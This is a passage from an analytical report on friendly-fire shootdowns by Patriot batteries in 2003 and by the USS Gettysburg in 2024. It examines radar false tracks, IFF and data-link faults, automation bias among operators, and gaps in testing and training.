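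An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director. According to Hawley, the board faulted him for failing to abort the engagement after launch, when it thought he had enough evidence to do so, and not for the order itself. Hawley considers this hindsight, and says that the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do. Riggs's account also suggests that there was little time to reconsider, since the radars showed the target destroyed within seconds. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

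The Washington Post's article does not say whether the operators broke any launch procedures. Central Command did not explain why the operators mistook a jet for a much faster missile. General John Abizaid, who headed the command, had asked for a review of the findings, but his spokeswoman did not know the result.

### Did the radars create a missile that was not there?

According to Central Command, the operators misidentified a real aircraft. Hawley instead writes that the radar produced a false missile track, later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The battery fired PAC-3 interceptors, which carry their own radar and destroy a target by hitting it. In his reconstruction, the PAC-3 searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and homed in on White's nearby jet. He doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

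Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and long-standing critic of Patriot, proposed a possible source of such false tracks in a memorandum of 20 April 2004, *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*. He suggested that Patriot radars close to one another had picked up each other's signals.

A radar measures an aircraft's distance by timing an echo. If the pulse takes a time *t* to go out and return, the aircraft is at a distance of *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. Suppose a second, similar radar is tracking the same aircraft in the same operating mode. Some of its pulses bounce off the aircraft towards the first radar. If the first radar accepts one of these as an echo of its own pulse, it calculates the wrong distance.

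Postol writes the apparent extra path as *dL* = *c dt* + *dR*, where *dt* is the difference in time between the two radars' pulses and *dR* is the difference in the distance they travel. The false target, or "ghost", appears *dL*/2 beyond the aircraft. In Postol's example, the second pulse arrives 0.1 milliseconds late. Light travels 30 km in that time, so the ghost appears 15 km too far away. It also appears too high, because the radar beam points upwards. An aircraft 20 km from the radar and 10 km above it would produce a ghost 35 km away and 17.5 km up.

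The ghost also has to move like a ballistic missile to be mistaken for one. Its apparent motion depends on how the aircraft's position and the delay change from pulse to pulse. Each extra microsecond of delay adds 150 metres to its apparent distance, so a delay that grew by 7 microseconds every second would add about a kilometre per second to its apparent speed, roughly three times the speed of sound. Postol calculated that for certain aircraft altitudes and distances between radars, a jet flying at 85% of the speed of sound could produce a ghost with the altitude, speed and rate of descent of an Iraqi short-range missile.

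Postol suggested in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) that the system might have matched false targets to real aircraft nearby. The operators would then have been looking at a real jet that appeared to move like a missile. This would explain how they could confuse the two when they fly so differently, and it could also reconcile Hawley's account with Central Command's.

If the hypothesis is right, the checks that the crew skipped might not have caught the mistake. If the ghost was moving at a missile's speed, the display would have shown a missile's speed. The jet's reply to an IFF query would have come from its true position, kilometres from the ghost, so the interrogator might not have matched it to the missile track. Waiting would have been a better test, because a ghost resembles a missile only while the aircraft and the radars are in the right positions. That may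 be why Alpha Battery's delay worked, although its crew may have seen an aircraft's speed on the display.

Postol's title accurately presents his idea as unproven. He had no recordings from that night, and he estimated the batteries' positions from a slide in an Army briefing. He also had to assume that one Patriot radar would accept another's pulses as its own. A trial with two radars and an aircraft could have tested this assumption, but his memorandum reports none.

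The evidence that Patriot crews were seeing false missiles is much stronger. Riggs and his team watched them appear in Kuwait before the invasion. Some were mislabeled friendly aircraft, and others matched nothing in the sky. Once, soldiers were concentrating on an apparent missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" The soldiers told the reporters they had almost shot down a Navy F-18.

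The false tracks continued after White's death. The next day, Echo's screens showed 15 ballistic missiles at once, according to Riggs's sources. The battery had lost contact with the coordination centre, so it was allowed to fire on its own authority, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held their fire.

Others besides Postol have pointed to interference. According to the Arms Control Association, the Army command responsible for the Patriots reported that electronic signals had interfered with one another on the crowded battlefield, and that this could have contributed to the mistaken interception of a US fighter. Hawley is more definite that interference caused the false track, but he does not say who established this or how. Neither source confirms that the interference came from one Patriot radar receiving another's echoes.

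John Pike, who runs the research organisation GlobalSecurity.org, offered a somewhat different explanation to Riggs. He said that every radar was reporting a separate track and that the volume of data had confused the computers. Such a correlation failure could produce duplicate tracks even if each radar measured correctly, but it would not by itself make a subsonic jet appear to follow a missile's flight path.

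Riggs's sources also reported false tracks during later training at Fort Bliss in Texas. This suggests that the problem was not confined to the unusual conditions in Iraq, though it doesn't rule out interference between Patriots, since several batteries may have been operating at Fort Bliss.

The Army's public statements do not settle the matter. *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*, released the same day as the findings on White's death, emphasised the nine successful interceptions and described the battlefield as "extremely dense and complex". An earlier internal Army paper, *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), said that problems with training and getting systems to work together may have contributed to the friendly fire.

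Patriots therefore almost certainly displayed missiles that did not exist, and interference probably helped produce the track that led to White's death. Postol's mechanism plausibly explains how, but no published measurement confirms it. If he is right, the radars were passing signals to each other by way of the aircraft, through an interface that nobody had designed. An inspector could have tested either radar alone and found nothing wrong. Raytheon's trainer told the troops in Kuwait that he could not get the system to reproduce the false tracks for training.

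A warning about the false tracks would have been useful even without an explanation of their cause. A Patriot battery in Jordan had seen them before the invasion, according to an internal Army report that Pike found on a public website. Nobody passed this on to the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait, and the report concluded that sharing the information could have minimised the problem. White's father said the only warning his son and the other pilots received was the news that a Patriot had shot down the Tornado.

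## What Patriot testing had shown before 2003, and what was changed afterwards

Even before the warning about false tracks in Jordan, other warnings had failed to reach Patriot crews. For about a decade before the war, crews in tests and exercises had been "shooting down" friendly aircraft with simulated missiles.

### Warnings from tests and exercises

Studies that Hawley worked on before the Army first fielded Patriot in January 1984 suggested that crews should not use automatic mode against aircraft. An engineer at the main contractor told him that the mode's firing logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in more crowded skies where misidentification is more likely. In its first instructions, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode.

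That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to direct every step. Hawley heard of close calls with friendly aircraft, but the Army came home overconfident in the automation. Joseph Cirincione, who led a congressional investigation of Patriot's performance, said in CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* (2004) that the best evidence supported between two and four successful interceptions out of 44.

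A 1996 Pentagon report described "very high 'fratricide' levels" in Patriot tests from the early 1990s, according to CBS News. The military confirmed friendly-fire problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one case, a crew would have destroyed a formation of four F-16s if its missiles had been real. Coyle, who oversaw the tests from 1994 to 2001, believed that the programme's managers knew about the misidentified aircraft but prioritised hitting targets.

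Coyle had written about one cause in 1995, eight years before the war. Government Executive reported that the services used different message formats, standards and terminology, and different algorithms for correlating tracks, all of which are interface problems.

The Army had more success in May and June 1996, when it tested an upgrade that included new software for countering anti-radiation missiles, the type of weapon that Patriot later mistook the Tornado for. According to DOT&E's *PATRIOT PAC-3 MISSILE SYSTEM* (1998), the Army tested each modification alone, then all of them together, and completed the trial successfully. The report gives no result for friendly aircraft.

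Joint tests and exercises had exposed the danger of Patriot shooting down friendly aircraft, but the Army went to war in 2003 without having fixed it or properly warned the crews. Testing each system alone can hide failures between systems, but that explains only part of Patriot's history.

### The Defense Science Board's findings

The Defense Science Board (2005) published a summary of its inquiry, which ran from August 2003 to June 2004, in January 2005. The full report is classified. The board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, destroyed eight and probably destroyed the ninth.

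Patriot's assigned role in this war was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, so the crews had no reason to fire at either friendly jet until the system mistook it for a missile.

The board was harshest about Mode 4, the encrypted IFF signal, which it said "performed very poorly", as many training exercises had already shown. A 2003 Army briefing obtained by Government Executive gave one reason. In earlier tests and exercises, so many units had queried the same aircraft that the aircraft's transponders became overloaded. A crew that repeats an unanswered query adds to this load.

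The board was puzzled that nobody had ever had the will to fix Mode 4. Coyle's explanation, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, was that the Pentagon had not considered IFF as important a purchase as large, visible programmes. This is one former official's opinion, but it is plausible because the equipment is spread across thousands of aircraft and ground units, so no single weapons programme suffers all the consequences when the equipment works badly.

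The links between Patriot, AWACS aircraft and Aegis warships were also weak. The board thought the military was "a long way from" having these systems routinely share and correlate their tracks, though people tended to assume they already did. A battery's closest connection was to its own battalion headquarters, and even that was sometimes poor. According to the Army briefing, not every unit had continuous access to the shared picture of the airspace, and controllers needed better ways to talk directly to aircraft.

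The board also criticised how Patriot operated. The procedure was largely automatic, and operators had learned to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of war the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. The board put the ratio of friends to enemies at 4,000 to 1.

The coalition deployed up to 40 American and 22 allied fire units, which the board rounded to 60. MIT Technology Review took this to mean that the coalition had deployed too many Patriots, but the published summary does not draw that conclusion.

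Raytheon's spokesman quoted the board's remark that two of the main shortfalls, in identification and situational awareness, were not limited to Patriot. The quotation was accurate but left out the board's other criticism, which concerned Patriot's own software, displays and procedures. The board recommended fixing Mode 4, creating safe return corridors for aircraft, improving the links and giving operators more control. It also cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had gone wrong.

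### Two errors or twenty

The number of dangerous errors to expect from millions of observations of friendly aircraft depends heavily on whether separate failures are independent. The following calculation illustrates this with invented rates. Patriot units make 2 million observations of friendly aircraft, and a dangerous error occurs when an aircraft gives no IFF reply and is also labeled a missile.

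| | Failures are independent | Silence makes a missile label ten times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Observations of friendly aircraft | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Observations with no IFF reply (1 in 100) | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Chance that a silent aircraft gets a missile label | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected dangerous errors | 2 | 20 |

An analyst who multiplied the two failure rates without checking whether the failures were connected would underestimate the danger tenfold. The Tornado's missing reply contributed to Patriot labelling it a missile, but nobody has published how much more likely it made that label. The rates are made up, so the fact that Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in the war is not evidence for the left-hand column.

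Real errors would also come in clusters. A transponder that has lost power stays silent for the rest of the flight, so several batteries may detect the same jet, and a single battery may detect it many times. Twenty errors could therefore involve far fewer than 20 aircraft.

An ordinary trial would probably not reveal whether the failures were connected. Even in the worse case, there is only one dangerous error per 100,000 observations, so a trial with 10,000 observations would average 0.1 errors and probably have none. Testers could learn much more by asking friendly pilots to switch off their transponders. In 3,000 observations of these aircraft, they would expect about three missile labels if the failures were connected, but only 0.3 if they were independent.

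Patriot's exercises had repeatedly produced friendly-fire errors, so the Army did not need a larger trial to learn that it had a problem.

### Hawley's study of the crews

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, the home of the Army's air defence school, asked the Army Research Laboratory to look into the shootdowns. He worried that operators paid too little attention to their displays and had an "absolute trust in automation". Boards of inquiry had already examined each step of the shootdowns, so Vane wanted to know how the Army had reached a point where they were almost inevitable. Hawley's team spent most of the summer and autumn reading the boards' documents, interviewing specialists and watching crews train.

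Two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units were against friendly aircraft, a rate of 18% that Hawley calls unacceptable. With so few engagements, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 2% to 52%. The coalition flew 41,000 flights, so the loss rate was about 1 in 20,500 flights. That low rate may have reassured planners, but a crew about to fire needs to know how often launches hit friendly aircraft.

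Hawley traces the errors to the system's design. Developers automated more and more of the work and left operators to handle whatever the computer could not. Nobody gave much thought to what those tasks were or whether people could do them. A series of operational tests then showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully solve the problem, and training and procedures did not reflect the test results.

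The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the classification errors, but it never tested this. A test would have been fairly simple in principle, since evaluators could have shown crews a mix of false and real missile labels and counted how many of the false ones they caught in the time available. Instead, most evaluations of the human side concentrated on controls, displays and user questionnaires. Operators who are new to a system may not know enough to report what they are missing.

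The operator's job had changed as well. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation. Patriot's semi-automatic mode corresponds roughly to level 5, where the computer acts if the operator approves, and its automatic mode to level 6, where the computer acts unless the operator vetoes it within a limited time. An operator who is confused and does nothing therefore prevents a launch in semi-automatic mode but permits one in automatic mode.

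Supervising a computer in this way takes more understanding than operating it by hand, yet the Army reduced training and crew experience after 1991. Its board of inquiry criticised the "rote drills" in Patriot training and thought the system too lethal for crews with so little preparation. The 2003 Army briefing added that officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill in tracking aircraft.

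Hawley's diagnosis is automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on an automated system's recommendations. People affected by it watch less closely and accept the computer's answer without weighing other evidence. He does not put most of the blame on the operators.

### Overtrust or missing information

The best evidence for Hawley's explanation comes from crews who held their fire, Alpha Battery on 2 April and Echo Battery the next day. They had much the same equipment as the crews who fired, so a willingness to doubt that equipment probably mattered. The comparison is imperfect because Alpha had more time and Echo had just been involved in a fatal error.

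Doubting the computer does little to help a crew that has no other information to check it against. The crew that shot down the Tornado had no data link, so it could not look up what other units knew. A crew that distrusts the computer every time it labels a target as a missile will avoid shooting down friendly jets, but it will also let real missiles through.

Overtrust also explains the F/A-18 shootdown less well than the Tornado shootdown. In Hawley's later account, the missiles launched because of the ambiguous order to bring the launchers to "ready", though a more sceptical officer might have ordered the missiles aborted after launch.

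Faults within Patriot are another possible explanation. Coyle told MIT Technology Review that the software was the system's main weakness. Postol argued that the interceptors' homing was also defective, because two of them turned sharply to reach jets that were flying very different paths from the targets the crews thought they were shooting at. If he is right, a better interceptor might have missed White's jet despite the mistaken launch. He made this argument outside the investigations, and neither Raytheon nor the Army discussed the technical details.

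Hawley had a stake in the question because he had warned about Patriot's automation in an unpublished 1992 paper. A technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything. His study also relied on documents, interviews and observation, and included no experiment to measure how much the crews trusted the system. But the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about automation, finishing its work in June 2004, four months before Hawley's team briefed Vane. Both groups drew on the Army's investigations, so their agreement is useful but not fully independent.

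Overtrust was itself the result of an interface failure if developers knew about the misclassification and the crews did not, because information had then failed to pass from one organisation to another. Hawley leaves this open, writing that users either never learned of the problems or learned of them and did little in response. In the second case, users would have failed to act on a warning, which better communication would not have prevented.

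The two explanations account for different parts of what happened. In the Tornado's case, failures between systems left the Patriot crew with little outside information, and overtrust made the crew less likely to use the minute it had. Better training alone would have made crews more careful, but they would still have been guessing. If only the links had been fixed, crews would have received information that they had learned to trust less than the computer's label.

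### Immediate changes and a troubled upgrade

The quickest change came after White's death, when the Air Force, which controls Patriot units' operations, withdrew their authority to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, so in Hawley's view this effectively took Patriot out of the war. The restriction did the coalition no harm, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot had to stop. The Air Force still controlled Patriot's engagements in 2017.

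The Army also added more oversight before a launch and used situations like those of 2003 to teach trainees to question the computer's classifications. According to Hawley, perhaps the most important change was that the Army accepted that Patriot can be wrong. But the Army did not lengthen training substantially, and it kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

The first major software upgrade after the war, Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), was supposed to fix many of the faults that had contributed to the shootdowns. Its operational test ran from mid-2006 to early 2007, and Hawley's team evaluated the human side. Hawley reports that simulated fratricides still happened far too often, as did the conditions that lead to them: crews lost their network connections, and the system dropped tracks or correlated them wrongly. He gives no count, so we cannot tell whether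 the rate had fallen since 2003.

The official account is more favourable. DOT&E's *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, from its report for fiscal year 2007, says that Patriot worked markedly better with other air defence systems in a joint demonstration than it had in 2002, though some issues remained. DOT&E also rated Patriot's performance against aircraft and cruise missiles as mixed, and found that some tasks required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. Both accounts can be right, because Patriot could exchange data more successfully while crews still misused it.

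The Army had only one simulator of the necessary type, so the test could cover only one battery at a time. The Army therefore could not use simulated targets to reproduce the situation of 2 April 2003, when two batteries and a coordination centre reinforced one another's mistake.

The crews also entered the test without the required level of skill, even though they had completed their scheduled training events. Planners rewrote parts of the test to work around this. When a poorly prepared crew makes a mistake, evaluators cannot tell whether the software or the training caused it.

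When a test reveals an equipment fault, the programme manager has to produce a plan to correct it. Other Army commands were responsible for correcting training faults, however, and the evaluators decided that they had no authority to demand a plan from those commands. They could send a warning, but the commands did not have to answer it. Meanwhile, Hawley's team came under heavy pressure to support releasing the upgrade on the promise of later fixes.

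PDB-6 came with a larger organisational proposal to put a fire coordination centre at each battalion. Hawley compares it to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser. The centre would bring together more people and information, and would decide when to fire instead of leaving that to the two operators in a battery's van. This addressed both overtrust and missing information, but someone still had to show that the centre's decisions were more accurate and fast enough. The proposal would also have concentrated authority, so a wrong track at the centre could mislead every battery below it. Hawley's 2017 account describes the added oversight but does not name the centre.

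### Problems that outlasted several upgrades

Some of the remaining work went slowly, as DOT&E's annual reports show. In *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, from fiscal year 2005, DOT&E recommended testing Patriot in exercises with allied forces and many types of aircraft. The table tracks this recommendation and three others.

| Recommendation to the Army | First made (fiscal year) | Still open (fiscal year) |
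|---|---|---|
| Test Patriot in joint and coalition exercises with many types of aircraft | 2005 | 2017 |
| Make the simulators represent IFF | 2006 | 2010 |
| Fly a test against a target that imitates an anti-radiation missile | 2007 | 2017 |
| Train operators to the level the system demands | 2010 | 2017 |

The first two matter because simulators that do not represent IFF cannot by themselves reproduce a friendly jet with a failed transponder. The Army did acquire a second simulator, and the test of the next upgrade, PDB-6.5, was the first in which a battalion saw the combined picture from two batteries. But DOT&E concluded in 2010 that the system had become too complex for its operators' abilities and training.

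The anti-radiation missile test was due in December 2007. Nine years later, according to DOT&E, the Army postponed it to 2021 because no suitable target was available. DOT&E wanted to use the test to check its models, and a real flight might also have helped engineers distinguish such missiles from descending jets.

DOT&E reported in fiscal year 2017 that operator training was still inadequate for complex engagements, as it had been in the tests of PDB-6, PDB-6.5 and PDB-7. Patriot hit all five of its targets in that year's flight tests, which again shows that it can perform well against missiles while its problems with operators and friendly aircraft remain unsolved. Hawley wrote the same year that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of upgrades, especially when events did not follow the script.

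The 2017 test evaluated PDB-8, a software upgrade meant to reduce false tracks and improve Patriot's use of Mode 5. In earlier developmental trials, the new software had queried aircraft too often, and its IFF had performed worse than the previous version's. Excessive queries had overloaded transponders in exercises before 2003, so the upgrade could have brought that problem back. The Army changed the software and planned to verify the fix in the 2017 test. DOT&E's public summary of the test does not list IFF among the remaining problems, but some shortfalls in effectiveness are classified.

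Even a perfect Mode 5 set would not have saved the Tornado if its power supply had failed, so a Patriot crew still needs another source of information to identify a friendly aircraft that does not reply.

The Defense Science Board had expected much of that information to come from the Medium Extended Air Defense System (MEADS), a more connected system that was due to replace Patriot by about 2015. The Pentagon decided not to field MEADS, according to DOT&E's *Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3)* (2014), so Patriot stayed in service. It is the Army's primary air and missile defence system, and 18 countries operate it, according to CSIS's *Patriot*.

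The Army turned instead to a new command network, the Integrated Air and Missile Defense Battle Command System (IBCS). Defense.info's *Army ADA Faces the Future* explains that IBCS is to serve the Army's whole missile defence force, starting with Patriot and another missile defence system, THAAD. In a flight test in November 2015, a Patriot interceptor destroyed a low-flying cruise missile using data that a separate radar had sent through the network. A battery connected in this way is much less isolated than one that depends on its own radar and a radio relay.

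The network could also spread one battery's wrong label to more screens, so DOT&E's repeated recommendation to hold exercises with many kinds of aircraft matters more for a connected Patriot than it did for an isolated one.

In a February 2020 trial, THAAD tracked a ballistic missile and passed the data to Patriot, which launched two interceptors. Both missed because the Army had loaded their software through a new process that contained an error. DOT&E reported that laboratory runs before the flight had not revealed the error because they used a different loading process. The Army corrected the process, and Patriot hit its target in a similar trial that October.

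The pandemic delayed the user test of the next software version, PDB-8.1, from June 2021 to a planned start in March 2022. The test results are several years old, so they cannot show how reliably a crew using 2026 software and networks would recognise a silent friendly jet.

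## The USS Gettysburg shootdown of 2024 and the friendly-fire losses of 2026

On 22 December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook American jets for cruise missiles as the jets returned to their carrier. They shot down one F/A-18F Super Hornet over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Both crew members of the downed jet ejected and survived.

The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado in 2003 had no data link or Mode 1 codes. Gettysburg had Mode 5, Link 16 and a network that pools radar data from several ships and aircraft, but all three had been having problems. The Navy released a 152-page investigation of the shootdown in December 2025, with the names and many of the conclusions blacked out, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

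### From the first strike to the second missile

Gettysburg belonged to the strike group of the carrier USS Harry S. Truman, which entered the Red Sea on 14 December to fight the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel movement that had been attacking merchant ships. Gettysburg was in charge of defending the group against missiles and drones, while a commander on the carrier controlled the fighters. In *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (2026), Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer who worked from the investigation, calls this division "a small but crucial disconnect". The people firing missiles therefore depended on the carrier for the jets' locations.

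The ships had little practice at this. Gettysburg had been with the carrier group on only 23% of the group's flying days in the first three months of the deployment. In the 45 days before the shootdown, it was with the group on 7 days, and it had rejoined the carrier just three days before the shootdown, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

The group first struck Houthi targets on the evening of 21 December. Members of the carrier's air wing could not recall anyone attending their rehearsal on behalf of the air defence commander. Gettysburg's crew had a couple of printed slides from the briefing. The slides left out the plan for the defending fighters, the zones where fighters and ships' missiles might both engage, and the ranges at which one would hand over targets to the other.

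Shukla gives the night's events in UTC, three hours behind Yemen. At 18:15 Gettysburg reported that it had lost Link 16, and the strike aircraft took off two minutes later. The link stayed down until just after 21:00. Meanwhile the Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the crew expected, so commanders reassigned some of the returning strike jets to defend the group. The reassignment "surprised" Gettysburg's captain, Air Force Times reported, and he called his superiors to raise concerns.

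All the strike aircraft had landed by 21:51, but some defending fighters, some jets acting as tankers and an E-2D Hawkeye radar aircraft were still flying. People on Gettysburg believed that every friendly aircraft was back on the carrier. They may have heard that the strike was over and assumed that the other aircraft had landed too, but this is a guess.

Gettysburg detected two incoming tracks at 23:23, and the crew labelled them "unknown". A minute or two later, the crew announced by radio that they were engaging the first track and launched an SM-2 anti-aircraft missile at it, in what the captain regarded as self-defence. About 40 seconds later, they launched a second missile at the other track.

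The first track was a tanker descending through 2,000 feet (600 metres) at 300 knots. It had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. Its crew watched the launch and assumed the ship was shooting at a drone, until the missile turned towards them. The second jet, which had recently taken fuel from the tanker, was five nautical miles (9 km) behind. Its pilot lit the afterburners, and the missile fired at it passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet, moments after the missile's motor burned out. Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

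A legal officer was the first on the strike group's staff to notice something was wrong. At 23:25 the officer saw friendly symbols on what people had been calling a cruise missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The staff officer overseeing the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Investigators concluded the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

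That seems a lot to expect in 40 seconds, most of which would have been spent working out what the first missile had hit. The delay is harder to excuse after the second launch, when a third American jet was still at risk. The legal officer's observation also matters because, by about the time of the first launch, at least one display in the strike group was showing the right identity for a jet that Gettysburg was treating as a missile.

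### How the faults changed the picture on the ship

A jet on Link 16 regularly transmits its position and identity, without being queried, in what the Navy calls a Precise Participant Location and Identification (PPLI) message. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a commentary published before the investigation, explains that these messages are sent automatically and appear on other units' screens without the aircrew having to speak.

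When Gettysburg lost the link, the messages stopped. Its radar could still detect the jets, but the crew had lost one of the two automatic ways of knowing whose they were. Restoring the link might not restore the labels at once, because the ship's software had to match each new report to a radar track, and some of those tracks could have begun during the outage.

The three-hour outage alone cannot explain the shootdown, because it ended more than two hours before the first launch. But investigators also described shorter, frequent losses in the preceding days and hours, and listed a "Link 16 PPLI issue" among the ship's deficiencies. The self-reports may therefore have been missing or unreliable even when the link was up.

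The other automatic source was IFF, and the watch team told investigators about several intermittent faults in it. One was "stale IFF video", meaning that the marks replies make on the operator's screen were sometimes out of date. A jet at 300 knots travels about 4.6 km in 30 seconds, so a mark 30 seconds old would be well behind the aircraft. An operator checking the jet's present position would find a radar track with no reply beside it. Stale marks are arguably more dangerous than a blank screen because they make the equipment appear to be working.

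At other times the screen did not display Mode 5 replies at all, so a jet could answer the ship's encrypted query correctly and still appear not to have replied. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power, but the published findings on the Gettysburg shootdown place the IFF problem on the ship, where a check of the jets' transponders would not have found it.

The remaining fault with a clear meaning was that IFF did not correlate with the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC). Naval Sea Systems Command describes CEC as a real-time network that combines data from many sensors. Link 16 carries finished tracks, but CEC units share their radar measurements, which the network's computers merge into a single track accurate enough to aim a missile.

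An IFF reply then has to be attached to that merged track. If the software cannot match them, the friendly label stays off the track the crew is looking at, or sits on a duplicate nearby. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain who now works at the RAND Corporation, said in TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* that systems like Aegis "occasionally misreport things or cause dual tracks". Gettysburg's crew could therefore have had excellent data on where a jet was while the software failed to tell them whose it was. (The watch team also complained of "IFF spiral tracks", apparently tracks that curled across the screen in a way that no aircraft was flying.)

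Two other problems left the crew with less information. A helicopter was landing on Gettysburg, so the ship had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the launches, and the Hawkeye overhead was having trouble with its radar. An operator who has watched a jet circle for an hour has some idea what it is even if its label disappears, but the crew may have had no such history for the two tracks that Gettysburg detected at 23:23.

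The passages that journalists and Shukla quote do not establish which of these faults removed the friendly labels from these jets. However, Gettysburg's crew misidentified two aircraft within about a minute and targeted a third, which is a strong hint that the cause was shared. Two unrelated transponder failures at the same time would be rare, but a single fault in the ship's display can remove the labels from every jet at once and would explain this pattern.

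A crew that did not know this could easily treat the second silent track as support for its view of the first. How strongly a missing reply suggested a missile also depended on how well the crew believed its equipment was working. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four friendly jets are in the air for every incoming missile, and that a working IFF displays replies from 98 of every 100 friendly jets. A track with no reply is then a missile about 93% of the time. If the ship displays only half of the replies it should, the share falls to about 33%. According to Air Force Times, investigators found that the crew had an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working.

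### Who knew about the faults

Many people knew that Gettysburg's systems were unreliable. Early in the deployment, the Navy identified "significant degradation" in the ship's main system for working with other units, according to Business Insider. The problems affected identification, track reporting and weapons coordination, among other things. Shukla writes that the ship deployed with known issues with IFF, CEC and Link 16.

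The watch officer's logbook also showed an average of 11 Mode 5 "casualties", or faults, a day in the week before the shootdown, although the design allows for none. In the last five hours, the IFF failed five times, and the crew reset it each time without reporting the problem to the strike group.

This broke the strike group's standing orders, which required every US ship to have "fully operable IFF systems". The Navy's formal definition of a casualty may help explain why nobody reported the problem. A fault counts only if the crew cannot correct it within 48 hours and it affects the ship's main mission. A fault that disappears after a reset never meets the first condition, however often it returns. The logbook used "casualty" more loosely, but if the crew applied the formal definition when deciding what to report, an IFF that failed 11 times a day might not have required a report.

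No evidence shows that the crew reasoned this way, and the standing orders should have settled the matter. Still, a reporting rule that applies to each fault separately works poorly for intermittent faults. The strike group needed to know how often the IFF was failing, but that number was in a logbook on the ship.

Some of the crew knew that the IFF was malfunctioning, but the operators on duty at the time of the shootdown did not, TWZ reported. Crew members who knew could have warned them in one sentence, without a working data link. The warning would have given the operators a reason to check a silent track with the carrier.

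How much the strike group's staff knew is less clear. Shukla writes that they were unaware of the IFF problems, while Air Force Times says the group had left them largely unaddressed. Both could be true if the staff knew in general that the ship had trouble working with other units but not how badly the IFF was performing that week. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted part of the blame, writing that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the strike group.

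A senior officer told reporters that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and that the Navy had found it "across the board". By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. Gettysburg's crew could reset the equipment and warn others about it, but rewriting the code was a job for the Navy's programme offices and their contractors.

The officer said that the Navy "discovered" how widespread the fault was, but did not say when. If this happened only after the shootdown, the strike group's commanders could not have known that other ships might have the same fault. But such problems were not new to the Navy. CNA, a research organisation, has long analysed them for the service, and its article *Navy Interoperability* reports that weapons systems that did not work together had frequently caused friendly aircraft to be misidentified over three decades.

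A later trial suggests that testing ships together in a planned exercise could have revealed more. In March 2025, three months after the shootdown, the cruiser USS Chosin and a destroyer tracked targets together over a CEC network. The exercise "revealed performance issues of both Aegis and CEC", according to DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program*. The public version of the report does not describe the issues, and Chosin may not have been running the same software as Gettysburg, so the exercise does not confirm what went wrong in December.

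### Training, backup and cohesion

The Navy's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), mentions none of this equipment. It lists three contributing causes of the misidentification: too few opportunities for Gettysburg and the strike group to train together, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion across the group. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up when a superior seems to be making a mistake.

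The full investigation treats people and equipment together, although the summary alone suggests that the remedy was better training. Investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", citing the deficient state of the IFF, CEC and Link 16, the poor proficiency of the watch teams on the ship and across the force, and the captain's ability to understand and mitigate both problems.

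The summary is consistent with the investigation because it describes the three human causes only as having "contributed", which leaves room for others. The faults removed the friendly labels. Because of poor cohesion and planning, the ship's crew did not know which jets were still in the air, so they had no other way to notice that labels were missing. For lack of backup, nobody corrected the captain's mistaken picture before the launch.

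Investigators concluded that people on watch across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the shootdown, a finding that is harder to reconcile with the equipment faults. But this describes the strike group as a whole. The carrier's approach controllers had heard from the tanker, and the air wing knew which jets had yet to land. There is no indication that this information reached Gettysburg's captain in the minute or two between detecting the tracks and firing. The finding shows that the information existed somewhere, as it did in the 1994 shootdown of the Black Hawks.

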